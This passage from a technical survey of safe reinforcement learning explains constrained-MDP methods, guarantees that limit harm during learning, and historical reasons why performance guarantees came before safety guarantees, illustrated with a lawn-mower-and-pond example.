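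Like Geibel and Wysotzki, Ray and colleagues preferred to set a limit on harm rather than guess a penalty for it. They rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's approach as a general definition because it rules out irreversible good actions along with bad ones. That objection is sound, but their own approach requires someone to specify a cost for every kind of harm, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement to return home does not.

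Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints. In each, one of three robots has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding things such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode. An unsafe step normally has a cost of 1. The benchmark scores the final policy on reward and on how far its cost exceeds the limit, and it also records the average cost per step over all of training. Ray and colleagues treat this average as a kind of regret for safety.

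The experiments tested two ordinary algorithms (PPO and TRPO), a "Lagrangian" version of each, and CPO. The Lagrangian versions raise the penalty for unsafe steps while the cost is over the limit and lower it otherwise. The figures are averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost of final policy | Cost per step during training |
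|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO was designed to respect the limit throughout training, but it caused more than twice as much harm during training as the Lagrangian methods, which have no such guarantee. Ray and colleagues called this surprising. The result is consistent with the theorem, which covers the exact update and allows some excess, but it shows that a theorem about an idealised algorithm may be little help in predicting how the program people run will behave.

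The Lagrangian methods still did about a quarter as much damage as an ordinary learner, and they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. An average over training does not show when the harm happens. Ray and colleagues point out that a learner whose rate of harm varies widely can have the same score as one whose rate is steady.

### Encouraging safety and guaranteeing it

By 2021, the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this research alongside work in control theory, which usually starts from a model of the robot, and sorted safety constraints into three levels.

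- Level III: the robot satisfies every constraint at every step.
- Level II: the robot satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability.
- Level I: the method encourages the robot to satisfy the constraints, for example with a penalty or a limit on expected total cost.

The limits in CPO and Safety Gym belong to level I. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition is closer to level II, with the probability taken over the learner's belief. Hans and colleagues aimed at level III, since they wanted to prevent every fatal transition, but their only supporting evidence came from simulations.

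The middle level can be weaker than it sounds, because Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each step separately. If the risks at each step are independent, a mower that stays dry with probability 0.99 on every step has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying dry for 1,000 steps.

An expected-cost limit can in principle reach the top level of safety. If costs are never negative and the limit is 0, a policy within the limit causes no harm, with probability 1. But the learner still has to find out which policies meet that limit, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of 0 may lead to poor rewards. They also note that most applications of reinforcement learning are still simulations that don't account for safety.

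Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, made a similar complaint from the perspective of program verification. They argued that most safe learning methods reduced the risk that the trained program would break a rule, but did not ensure safety during training. Those that did either needed a great deal of computation or made strong assumptions about the environment. Their method gives the learner limited knowledge of how its actions work and lets it observe which nearby states are dangerous.

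Work from 2026 still spans these levels. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO and its bound on how far each update can exceed the limit. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, reports stronger results, including a 2022 algorithm called Triple-Q that learns with no constraint violations by using optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. The constraint there limits average cost, so a mower allowed one slide per 100 steps could slide that often without violating it. The newer directions Wei lists include a 2025 method for making language models safer and ways of giving learners a better starting point so that they explore less dangerously.

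## Guarantees that cover behaviour during learning

An owner who lets a mower learn in a real garden might want, at a minimum, for it never to get worse than it already is. Theorems from 2002 and 2015 guarantee versions of this. Later theorems limit the total harm done during learning or rule out dangerous actions altogether, but most of them require more knowledge.

### Small steps that don't make the policy worse

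Policy iteration is a standard method that evaluates the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest value in every state. The new policy is never worse than the old one if the values are exact, but it can be worse if they are approximate. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, the switch may lower a state's value by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 18e when γ = 0.9.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the full switch with a partial one. Their conservative policy iteration keeps the old policy π on most steps and follows a candidate policy π′ on a small share α:

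π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

They multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that values lie between 0 and the largest reward R. The advantage of an action is how much the learner gains on this scale by taking the action once and then returning to π. Let A be the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the states that π visits, and let m be the size of its largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single state. They proved that the gain in value is at least

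α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγm/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

The subtracted term accounts for the new actions leading the learner into different states, where the candidate may do badly. For small α, this penalty is roughly proportional to α² while the gain is proportional to α, so a small enough step always helps if A is positive. Setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a net gain of at least A²/8R.

Suppose the mower always mows the level ground, γ is 0.8, and the candidate policy is to mow the bank. On the new scale, the level-ground policy is worth 1, and a single pass along the bank followed by level ground is worth 1.08, so A is 0.08. With R = 2, α is 0.002, so the mower mows the bank on one pass in 500. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.0004, and the true gain is about 0.0008.

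The old policy never slid into the pond, and the new one slides in on one pass in 5,000. Later updates send the mower along the bank on a larger share of passes. Each update is still an improvement by the theorem's standard, which is expected return, because with this discount factor expected return rises even as the risk of sliding into the pond grows.

The learner also has to estimate A before each update, and the guarantee does not cover the trials it runs to do this. In each trial it follows the current policy for a while, takes one action at random, and then continues. For the mower, half of these random actions are passes along the bank, so one trial in 20 ends in a slide. With a tolerance of 0.04 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Kakade and Langford's formula requires more than five million trials per update, resulting in over 250,000 slides.

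Someone must put the mower back after each trial. Kakade and Langford assume a "restart distribution", which lets the learner start again from states drawn at random, and they acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience. The guarantee also covers only the average value over those restart states. If the trials start all over the lawn but the mower starts each day at the shed, an update can raise the average and still make the mower perform worse from the shed.

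With probability at least 1 − δ, every update in conservative policy iteration improves the policy by this measure, and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the method that proposes candidates. CPO, published 15 years later, takes small steps based on similar reasoning. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration and a later extension of it still had no versions that guarantee improvement at every step when a function approximator replaces the table.

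### Testing a new policy before using it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tried conservative policy iteration on a four-by-four grid and found that it needed more than the 1,400 runs their plots covered to make a single change. They noted that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to explain how the method scales, not to provide a practical guarantee.

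Their own method lets the user set a minimum performance ρ and a probability δ. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it outputs a policy whose expected return is below ρ is at most δ. The user would normally set ρ to the performance of the policy already in use.

The method works from recorded runs of existing policies:

1. It puts a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
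2. It uses the training set to find one promising candidate policy.
3. It uses the test set to compute a lower limit on the candidate's expected return that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If this limit is at least ρ, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

The split matters because testing two policies on the same data would give two chances to accept a bad one, so the error rate could be as high as 2δ. The problem would be far worse in a search over thousands of policies.

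Step 3 uses importance sampling to evaluate a policy that has never been run. Each recorded run gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose a website's old policy shows a certain advert on one visit in five, and the new policy would show it on every visit. A record of three visits gets a nonzero weight only if the site showed that advert all three times. This occurs in one record in 125, and that record gets a weight of 125. The estimate is right on average but varies a great deal, so the method needs a lot of data when the new policy differs much from the old.

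Thomas and colleagues tested three ways to compute the lower limit. The first is valid without further assumptions. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, make assumptions that are usually false but reasonable with enough data, so the researchers called the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the algorithm using the first limit found improvements from 900 runs, or from 400 with a method that kept candidates closer to the old policy. The bootstrap version could find them from as few as 50.

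The algorithms had an allowed error rate of 5 per cent. In the grid task and in a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's data, they never accepted a policy below the minimum. In Mountain Car, they accepted one in less than 0.6 per cent of cases.

The guarantee weakens when a learner repeats the procedure. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in an erratum. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. Most of the paper's experiments also use a version of the procedure that reuses its test data. The theory covers this reuse only until the first change of policy.

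This is a practical form of safety for a business with an acceptable policy and years of records, because it needs no resets and no trials of unapproved policies. But "safe" here again means that the expected return is high enough. If a mower's old policy occasionally took the bank, its records could be good enough to justify always taking the bank, since that is worth 6.43 instead of 5 when γ = 0.8.

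### Violations that cancel out

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a requirement to do at least as well as a baseline is one example of a constraint on an expected total. Some algorithms enforce it by building up a budget. If a mower must always have at least 90 per cent of what the baseline would have earned, after nine passes over the level ground it can make one pass that earns nothing. The budget could never cover entering the pond, because the mower would earn nothing from then on. Efroni and colleagues consider such methods too conservative to perform well in practice.

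They studied the general problem, a constrained MDP in which the learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. The learner acts for K episodes of H steps, and every episode starts in the same state. It may exceed its cost limits while learning, but the total excess must grow more slowly than K, so that the average excess per episode goes to zero.

There are two ways to add up the excess. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and let d be the limit. The signed total is

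(C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (C_K − d)

The alternative is to count only the positive terms:

max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d)

Suppose the owner puts the mower back on the grass every morning and sets a limit of 0.2 expected slides per day. The mower tries a different policy on each of three days.

| Day | Passes along the bank | Expected slides | Signed excess | Positive excess only |
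|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to five | 0.41 | +0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | None | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | One | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.21 |

The mower has not violated its limit by the signed total, even though it ran twice the permitted risk on the first day. It could repeat this three-day pattern forever and still meet any bound on signed violations. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem, in which a learner oscillates between safe and unsafe policies and accumulates no violation.

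Cancellation also affects regret, the performance measure. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more reward than the best policy that respects it, so its regret for that episode is negative. The extra reward from a forbidden trip along the bank then offsets poor mowing on other days. Counting only positive terms prevents this too.

### Bounds that forbid cancellation

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on the positive excess for OptCMDP, an algorithm that adapts UCRL2. Like UCRL2, it is optimistic about rewards and transitions, but it is also optimistic about costs, because a pessimistic estimate might wrongly exclude the best permitted policy. With this algorithm, the mower would treat the bank as harmless until it had evidence of harm.

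Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the bound on both regret and positive excess as

H²√(S²AK)

for S states and A actions. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the average excess per episode is certain to fall below 0.1 only after 200 million episodes. The square root comes from the same kind of argument as the bound for UCRL2.

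Efroni and colleagues also analysed Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty for violating the constraints as they learn. These methods need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use, but the analysis could bound only their signed totals. Efroni and colleagues believed that this limitation came from the methods themselves and not only from their analysis. The methods that had come closest to the cost limits in the Safety Gym experiments therefore had the weaker theoretical guarantees at this point.

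*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gave a Lagrangian-type method with a bound on the positive excess. It also explained that if the positive excess adds up to at most B, then at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. As in PAC-MDP learning, this bounds the number of mistakes, but here the mistakes are constraint violations.

That count depends heavily on the rate. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) puts the earlier method's bound at T^0.93 for T episodes and improves it to √T. Over a million episodes with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the √T bound allows 10,000 bad episodes, or 1 per cent. T^0.93 is about 380,000, and dividing by 0.1 gives 3.8 million, which is more than the number of episodes, so the earlier bound allows every episode to be bad.

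None of these methods keeps every episode within the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* attributes this to the problem itself, since a learner that knows nothing about costs or transitions can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it.

### Staying within the limit in every episode

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives the learner a known safe policy, a baseline whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The learner is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs. At first its estimates are so uncertain that it can't certify any policy, so it runs the baseline. After enough episodes, even its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the limit. The learner can then certify policies close to the baseline as well, and it begins to choose among them.

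In a simplified version for the mower, the baseline mows only the level ground and the limit is again 0.2 slides per day. The mower has never mowed the bank, so it must assume that every pass there ends in the pond. It can plan one pass on one day in five, because even in that worst case the expected number of slides is 0.2 per day. As it learns that the risk is lower, it can mow the bank more often. Once it has learned that the risk is 10 per cent, it can plan two passes every day, with an expected 0.19 slides per day.

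The unused part of the limit lets the mower explore. If the owner tolerated no slides, the mower would have to stay on the level ground. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves a related result for learners whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. Their regret bound must depend on how far below the limit the safest policy lies, and it grows as that gap narrows. The same paper shows that if a strictly safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, the learner can find one in a constant number of episodes, so its total violation stays constant.

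As with CPO, a learner that always stays within a limit on expected cost can still do harm often. A theorem must constrain individual actions to rule out harm entirely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) studies constraints on every step of every episode, but its learner doesn't know which actions are safe at the start, so its guarantee bounds the total violation without ruling violations out. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that requiring a learner to stay within a set of safe states and actions is a special case of limiting the cost per episode, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.

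### No dangerous action at any step

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, added a condition of this kind to PAC-MDP learning. They mark dangerous actions with negative rewards. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold:

- The learner never receives a negative reward, however long it runs.
- The number of steps on which its value is more than ε below that of the best safe policy is at most a polynomial in the relevant quantities.

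The probability δ applies to the entire run. Roderick and colleagues contrast this with allowing a fixed small risk at every step, which makes a dangerous action certain in the long run.

The learner knows all the rewards from the start, so it can tell which actions are immediately dangerous, but without the transition probabilities it can't tell which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every option is dangerous. For example, a tightrope walker who loses balance has not yet come to harm but can no longer avoid it.

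Ordinary PAC-MDP learners find out what an action does by trying it. A learner that must never make a fatal mistake can't try an action until it knows every state the action might lead to, so it has to learn about that action from a different action.

Roderick and colleagues give the learner this link as a set of analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the analogies specify how the outcomes correspond and set an upper limit on how much the transition probabilities differ. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before walking a high one. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, practice on the low one shows which steps are safe on the high one.

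Suppose the mower's garden has a second bank, as steep as the first, that ends in flat lawn. If the mower knows that the two banks behave alike, it can learn on the second, where sliding does no harm, that it slides off on one pass in ten, and stay away from the pond.

If the mower never slides, it has to decide when it has seen enough. For this it also needs to know a number τ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. With τ = 0.01, a mower that could slide would complete 1,000 practice passes without sliding with a probability of only about 1 in 23,000, so after that many passes without a slide it can conclude that sliding is impossible. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the assumption would be false, and the mower would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no slide and wrongly concluding that the bank is safe.

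The learner starts with a set of state-action pairs known to be safe, within which it can move freely. The Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm expands this set.

1. It computes the policy that would be best if everything uncertain turned out well, and lists the actions that this policy might take.
2. If all of those actions are in the safe set, it follows the policy.
3. Otherwise, it looks for actions on that route that lie just outside the safe set, and tries similar actions inside the set to learn about them.
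4. It adds an action to the safe set once it knows the possible outcomes and has a safe way back from each of them.

Step 4 requires every action on the way back to resemble one already in the safe set. Roderick and colleagues defend this strong assumption by arguing that, without such a resemblance, a learner might never be able to expand its safe set far enough to match the best safe policy.

They tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous states and on a simple platform game. They gave the ordinary algorithms the same analogies because exploration would otherwise have taken too long. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each algorithm entered.

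| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based Interval Estimation | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| Random action on a share of steps | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

ASE also took far fewer poor steps than safe versions of R-MAX and random exploration, because it investigated only actions that might lie on a good route. The theorem doesn't reflect this advantage. Its bound is about 8 × 10¹⁴ poor steps, ignoring constants and the factor for δ, for 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, assuming short travel times and τ = 0.01. This is 20 times the R-MAX figure in Strehl and colleagues. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound.

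Comparing the learner with the best safe policy leaves some losses uncounted. The safe region includes only actions from which the learner can return to its starting set. If the learner in the two-door example could wait outside, the good room would be excluded because it has no exit. The best safe policy would then be to wait forever and earn nothing, and a learner that did the same would be counted as making no mistakes.

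### Learning behind a filter

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and puts a safety filter between it and the environment. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. Engineers have long used such filters in control systems, but several researchers had reported that they interfere with learning or lower the final performance.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an ideal filter does not lower the final performance. They define a set of failure states that the learner must avoid with probability exactly 1. From some states this is impossible, because every policy carries some risk. The largest region in which a policy can stay forever without risking failure is the maximal safe set. A perfect filter meets two conditions everywhere in this set:

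- It replaces any action that might lead out of the set with one that can't.
- It leaves every other action unchanged.

The theorem guarantees that the learner never leaves the safe set, whatever algorithm proposes the actions. An algorithm that converges in ordinary discounted MDPs also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best achievable with the filter, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

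The main step in the proof shows that the best result over all the learner's proposals equals the best result over all safe actions. The learner can propose any action, but the filter ensures that the environment receives only safe ones, and it leaves safe proposals unchanged.

In the garden, a perfect filter replaces every attempt to mow the bank with a pass over the level ground. Q-learning can then try "bank" infinitely often, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires, without a slide. With γ = 0.8, both of its table entries converge to 5, the value of the best safe policy.

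The convergence result still requires the original algorithm's conditions. In the two-door example, if neither room counts as a failure, the filter allows both doors, and Q-learning would still have to go through each infinitely often. If the bad room counts as a failure, the filter's designer must already have known where it was. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes, and it requires a region of zero risk, which may not exist. If the level ground carried even a one in a million chance of a slide, the maximal safe set would be empty and the theorem would not apply.

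Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard neural-network algorithm, and used two approximate filters to screen its actions. One uses a learned estimate of how safe a state is. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car stops safely within 100 simulated steps.

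Over five runs of each task, the simulating filter allowed no collisions or crossings. The estimating filter allowed some, though fewer than occurred with unfiltered SAC or CPO. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher return, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

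These results are encouraging, but the counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The fallback policy used by both filters was also trained by reinforcement learning, for two million steps. Oh and colleagues also chose the estimating filter's threshold by running the experiment with several values and comparing returns and violations. This preparation does no harm in a simulator, but a real car would have needed protection during those two million steps as well.

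### Safe control of a linear system

In a simple enough system, a rough model can take the place of a perfect filter. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a system with one number as its state:

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ

Here x might be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, u the heating or cooling applied, and w random noise. The expected next state is ax + bu, but the learner doesn't know a and b. It receives a penalty of qx² + ru² at each step, so it does best by keeping the temperature near the target without using much energy. It must also keep the expected next state between two fixed limits.

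Schiffer and Janson gave an algorithm whose regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and which satisfies the safety constraints on all T steps with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. Earlier algorithms for this problem had regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the two rates give regret of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because that is the best possible rate even without safety constraints.

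The learner needs to know a range for each of a and b in advance, because otherwise its first action could break the limits for some possible values. It also needs an initial controller that stays within the limits with a small margin, which it uses for the first √T steps while adding small random changes. It then estimates a and b, computes a good controller, and corrects the new controller's actions whenever they might be unsafe for any values it still considers possible.

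Suppose the room is 4 degrees too warm and the expected temperature on the next step must be within 3 degrees of the target. If a lies between 0.8 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1, the learner needs at least 2 units of cooling to guarantee this. Once learning has narrowed a to between 0.89 and 0.91 and b to between 0.79 and 0.81, 0.82 units are enough.

The constraint can also speed up learning. An ordinary linear controller sets u to a fixed multiple of x, so the data can't separate the effect of a from that of b. When the limits often force a correction, u is no longer a fixed multiple of x, and the error in the estimates shrinks faster.

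The limits apply to the expected temperature, not the actual one. If the expected temperature is at the upper limit and the noise is normally distributed, the room will be too warm half the time. Schiffer and Janson chose this definition because no controller can keep the state within fixed limits forever when the noise is unbounded. For bounded noise, the definition is equivalent to a strict limit on the state. The result covers only systems with one state variable and one control.

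### Who supplies the safe start

Sometimes the safe starting point already exists. A company with a working advertising policy can use it as the baseline for Thomas and colleagues' method, and an industrial plant usually has a controller. For the linear system, Schiffer and Janson show that a simple linear controller can serve as the starting point if the noise is bounded and the initial ranges for a and b are narrow enough. Those ranges still have to be established from physics or earlier measurements.

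Perfect filters are much harder to obtain. Deciding whether an action is safe requires knowing every state it might lead to and whether a safe policy exists from there. Calculating this exactly requires a model and becomes impractical with more than a few dimensions, and the car in Safety Gymnasium has 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. Oh and colleagues' best filter avoided the exact calculation because it had a simulator and because a stopped car was known to be safe, but a helicopter in flight has no equivalent of stopping.

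If engineers instead train the filter by trial and error, they face the original problem again, because no filter blocks unsafe actions during that training. The theorem separates safety from performance, as Oh and colleagues claim, but engineers must first solve the safety problem by other means.

### Old forms, new comparisons

These results keep the mathematical forms of the earlier theory. The comparison policy and the knowledge available at the start are different.

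| Work | Form of the guarantee | Comparison policy | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Regret and violation grow as √K | Best policy within the cost limits | None about which policies are safe |
| Roderick and colleagues | Polynomial number of poor steps | Best policy that can always return safely | Dangerous rewards, a safe set, analogies, τ |
| Oh and colleagues | Convergence | Best policy that never fails | A perfect filter |
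| Schiffer and Janson | Regret grows as √T | Best linear controller with safety corrections | Ranges for a and b, a safe controller |

Oh and colleagues cite Watkins and Dayan's proof as one that also applies to a filtered environment. Roderick and colleagues adapted the PAC-MDP proof for Model-based Interval Estimation, and Efroni and colleagues built directly on UCRL2.

Comparing an agent with the best safe policy instead of the unrestricted optimum can change which steps count as mistakes. For example, with γ = 0.8, a mower that always stays on the level ground has a policy worth 5, while the unrestricted optimum is worth 6.43. If the tolerance is 1, the gap is too large, so the mower makes a mistake on every step under the original PAC-MDP definition. But if sliding counts as dangerous, the level-ground policy is the best safe one, and the mower makes no mistakes.

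## Why performance guarantees came first

The safety guarantees of the 2020s rest largely on proofs that were already at least ten years old. The theorists who wrote those proofs could have asked about harm, but most did not. There are five main explanations, and several could be true together.

### Questions borrowed from learning theory

When theorists turned to reinforcement learning in the 1990s, computational learning theory already had a precise way to ask how much data a program needs. They may have applied the same question to reinforcement learning. If so, their theorems should be about the number of samples and mistakes, with errors during training added to a total but not treated as harm.

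In his thesis, Kakade asks how much data an agent must collect, and calls this question "analogous to the classical issue of the sample complexity in supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). Strehl and Littman also trace the PAC definition to supervised learning. Some researchers worked in both fields. Michael Kearns coauthored seven of the 14 papers listed in *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, and had already written a book on computational learning theory with Umesh Vazirani in 1994.

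Strehl and Littman also explain how researchers adapted the definition to reinforcement learning, where a program's performance matters while it is still learning. They write that researchers restricted this overlap between learning and performing to varying degrees "for the sake of analytic tractability", that is, to keep the proofs manageable. Fiechter's reset button is one such restriction.

Learning theory explains the finite-time theorems well, but not the earlier convergence theorems, which came from dynamic programming and stochastic approximation. It also doesn't explain regret, which Thompson used in 1933 to reduce the number of people given the worse treatment. Kakade also knew that the analogy was imperfect, and noted in the thesis that an agent's actions affect its environment and that no sharp boundary separates training from testing. A theorist who noticed this could have asked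 what harm an agent might do before it has learned. The question borrowed from learning theory is a better explanation for why theorists started measuring performance than for why they continued.

### Games and simulators

A backgammon program can lose a million games against itself without harming anyone. If most learning took place in settings like this, theorists had little reason to limit failures, and interest in safety should have grown when learning programs began to control equipment.

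Kakade's introduction describes one group of problems, such as chess, Tetris, Go and backgammon, in which the designer knows the environment completely. The agent needs experience only because calculating the best policy exactly would take too long. Each sample is a simulated move, so the number of samples is a proxy for computing time, and a disastrous move counts the same as a good one.

In other problems the designer doesn't know the dynamics, but Kakade notes that many successful applications still had a physical simulator or some other way to practise offline. In a 2001 project, for example, a human pilot flew a helicopter by remote control to collect data, and the researchers used the data to build a model for planning. The pilot could safely reach conditions where they could not otherwise have gathered data, so the algorithm didn't need a way to explore safely.

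Theorists also formalized simulators as generative models, which return a sample reward and next state for any state and action the learner queries. In the two-door example, the learner could query the reward in each room and then walk through the correct door. In 1999, Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng used such a model to find good actions. The number of samples they needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with how far ahead the learner plans. The learner can't make irreversible mistakes in this setting, because it can query any state at any time.

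Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the successes of the period as backgammon, job-shop scheduling, elevator dispatching and option pricing, all problems "where safety is not a concern or is easily achieved". Later work on safety involved applications where it was a concern. Hans and colleagues worked on gas turbines at Siemens, and Moldovan and Abbeel had a helicopter in mind.

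However, theorists often deliberately ruled out simulators. Nine of the 14 papers in the chronology study a single thread of experience, with no resets and no generative model. Kakade calls this the "purest" setting and writes that the agent there "must cope with any youthful mistakes it makes". Simulators explain why practitioners could manage without safety guarantees, but they are a weaker explanation for why these theorists did.

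Kakade considers poor performance during learning acceptable when the agent can practise offline or has a set learning period. For an agent with neither, he suggests maximising total reward over the whole run. This objective counts early mistakes, but again as lost reward.

### Making the algorithms work

A third possibility is that theorists first had to show that the algorithms worked at all. A limit on harm would be of little use for a learner that might never learn anything. If so, proofs of convergence should have come first, then proofs of speed, then proofs of safety, which is roughly what happened.

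In the early 1990s, theorists had few convergence guarantees to build on. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, reported that nobody knew how Q-learning's convergence guarantee extended beyond tables, even to the simplest formulas. Bradtke wrote in 1992 that the few convergence results for this family of algorithms covered only finite-state systems in discrete time. Boyan and Moore published examples of divergence in 1995.

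This explanation is persuasive for the 1990s but less so afterwards. By 2002, E3 and R-MAX had finite-time guarantees for finite MDPs, so theorists could have started work on safety there. Researchers also began work on safety before the problem of convergence was solved in general. Achiam and colleagues published CPO for neural networks in 2017, yet in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Annaswamy and Fradkov wrote that there was still no analytical guarantee that a neural controller's weights would converge.

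Some safety guarantees hold even if the learner fails to learn. Perkins and Barto's guarantees come from the set of actions available to the learner, so they hold for almost any learning algorithm, including one that picks actions at random.

### The wish for general theorems

Without further information, no learner can avoid the bad room in both versions of the two-door example. A theorem covering every finite MDP therefore could not guarantee safety. If this is why performance guarantees came first, we would expect theorists to mention irreversible mistakes but set them aside, and safety guarantees to appear wherever researchers accepted prior knowledge.

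Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that nobody could expect a learner to guess the right first action. Strehl and Littman called early mistakes "inevitable given that the environment is initially unknown". Later guarantees that rule out dangerous actions depend on prior knowledge, such as a safe starting set or a perfect filter.

Theorists did not always insist on generality, though. The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues requires a finite diameter, which excludes the garden with the pond. Theorists willing to make a restrictive assumption to prove a performance guarantee could have made another to prove a safety guarantee.

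These assumptions are arguably different in kind. UCRL2 doesn't need to know the diameter, so its users have nothing to supply, but an engineer has to find a safe starting policy for each new machine. That is a fair reason to find safety theorems less attractive. Still, the impossibility result only rules out safety without knowledge, so theorists could have asked how much knowledge is enough.

### Harm as low reward

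Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a pole-balancing program in 1983 in which the learner received a signal only when it failed, because the pole had fallen too far or the cart had reached the end of its track. Its only objective was to avoid failure. Researchers used to such problems might reasonably have thought that reward already accounted for harm.

Sutton and colleagues wrote about a walking robot in the same way. A designer may be unable to specify the path of each limb but can specify an objective such as "moving forward, maintaining equilibrium, not damaging the robot", which makes damage one more term in the sum. If theorists generally thought like this, their examples should include penalties for harm but no separate limits on it. The early literature mostly fits this pattern.

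On this explanation, the early theorists didn't think they had left safety out. They could say that a performance guarantee is also a safety guarantee if the penalties are right. But their theorems don't support this, even with the right penalties, because a PAC-MDP bound doesn't count damage already done and a regret bound loosens as the penalties rise.

Sutton and colleagues also name "constrained optimization" as the key issue in optimal control, so they knew an objective could come with constraints, but the method they then present, Q-learning, does not include any.

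### Stated reasons and later inferences

The theorists' writings support some of these explanations better than others. Kakade said where the question came from, and Strehl and Littman said why researchers simplified it. The wish for general theorems is the best documented explanation for leaving irreversible mistakes aside, because Brafman and Tennenholtz gave an explicit reason for not demanding more of a learner.

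The idea that simulators led theorists to overlook safety is inferred from the problems they worked on. The idea that they deliberately postponed safety is also an inference, based mainly on the order of publication. Kakade's introduction gives reasons for counting samples but doesn't explain why harm is left out.

### Stability in adaptive control

Engineers in the field of adaptive control had already faced a similar problem. They design controllers that adjust themselves while running a system whose behaviour is partly unknown. The field's early applications were autopilots. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) explains that aircraft needed controllers that could compensate for changes in altitude, speed and flight configuration.

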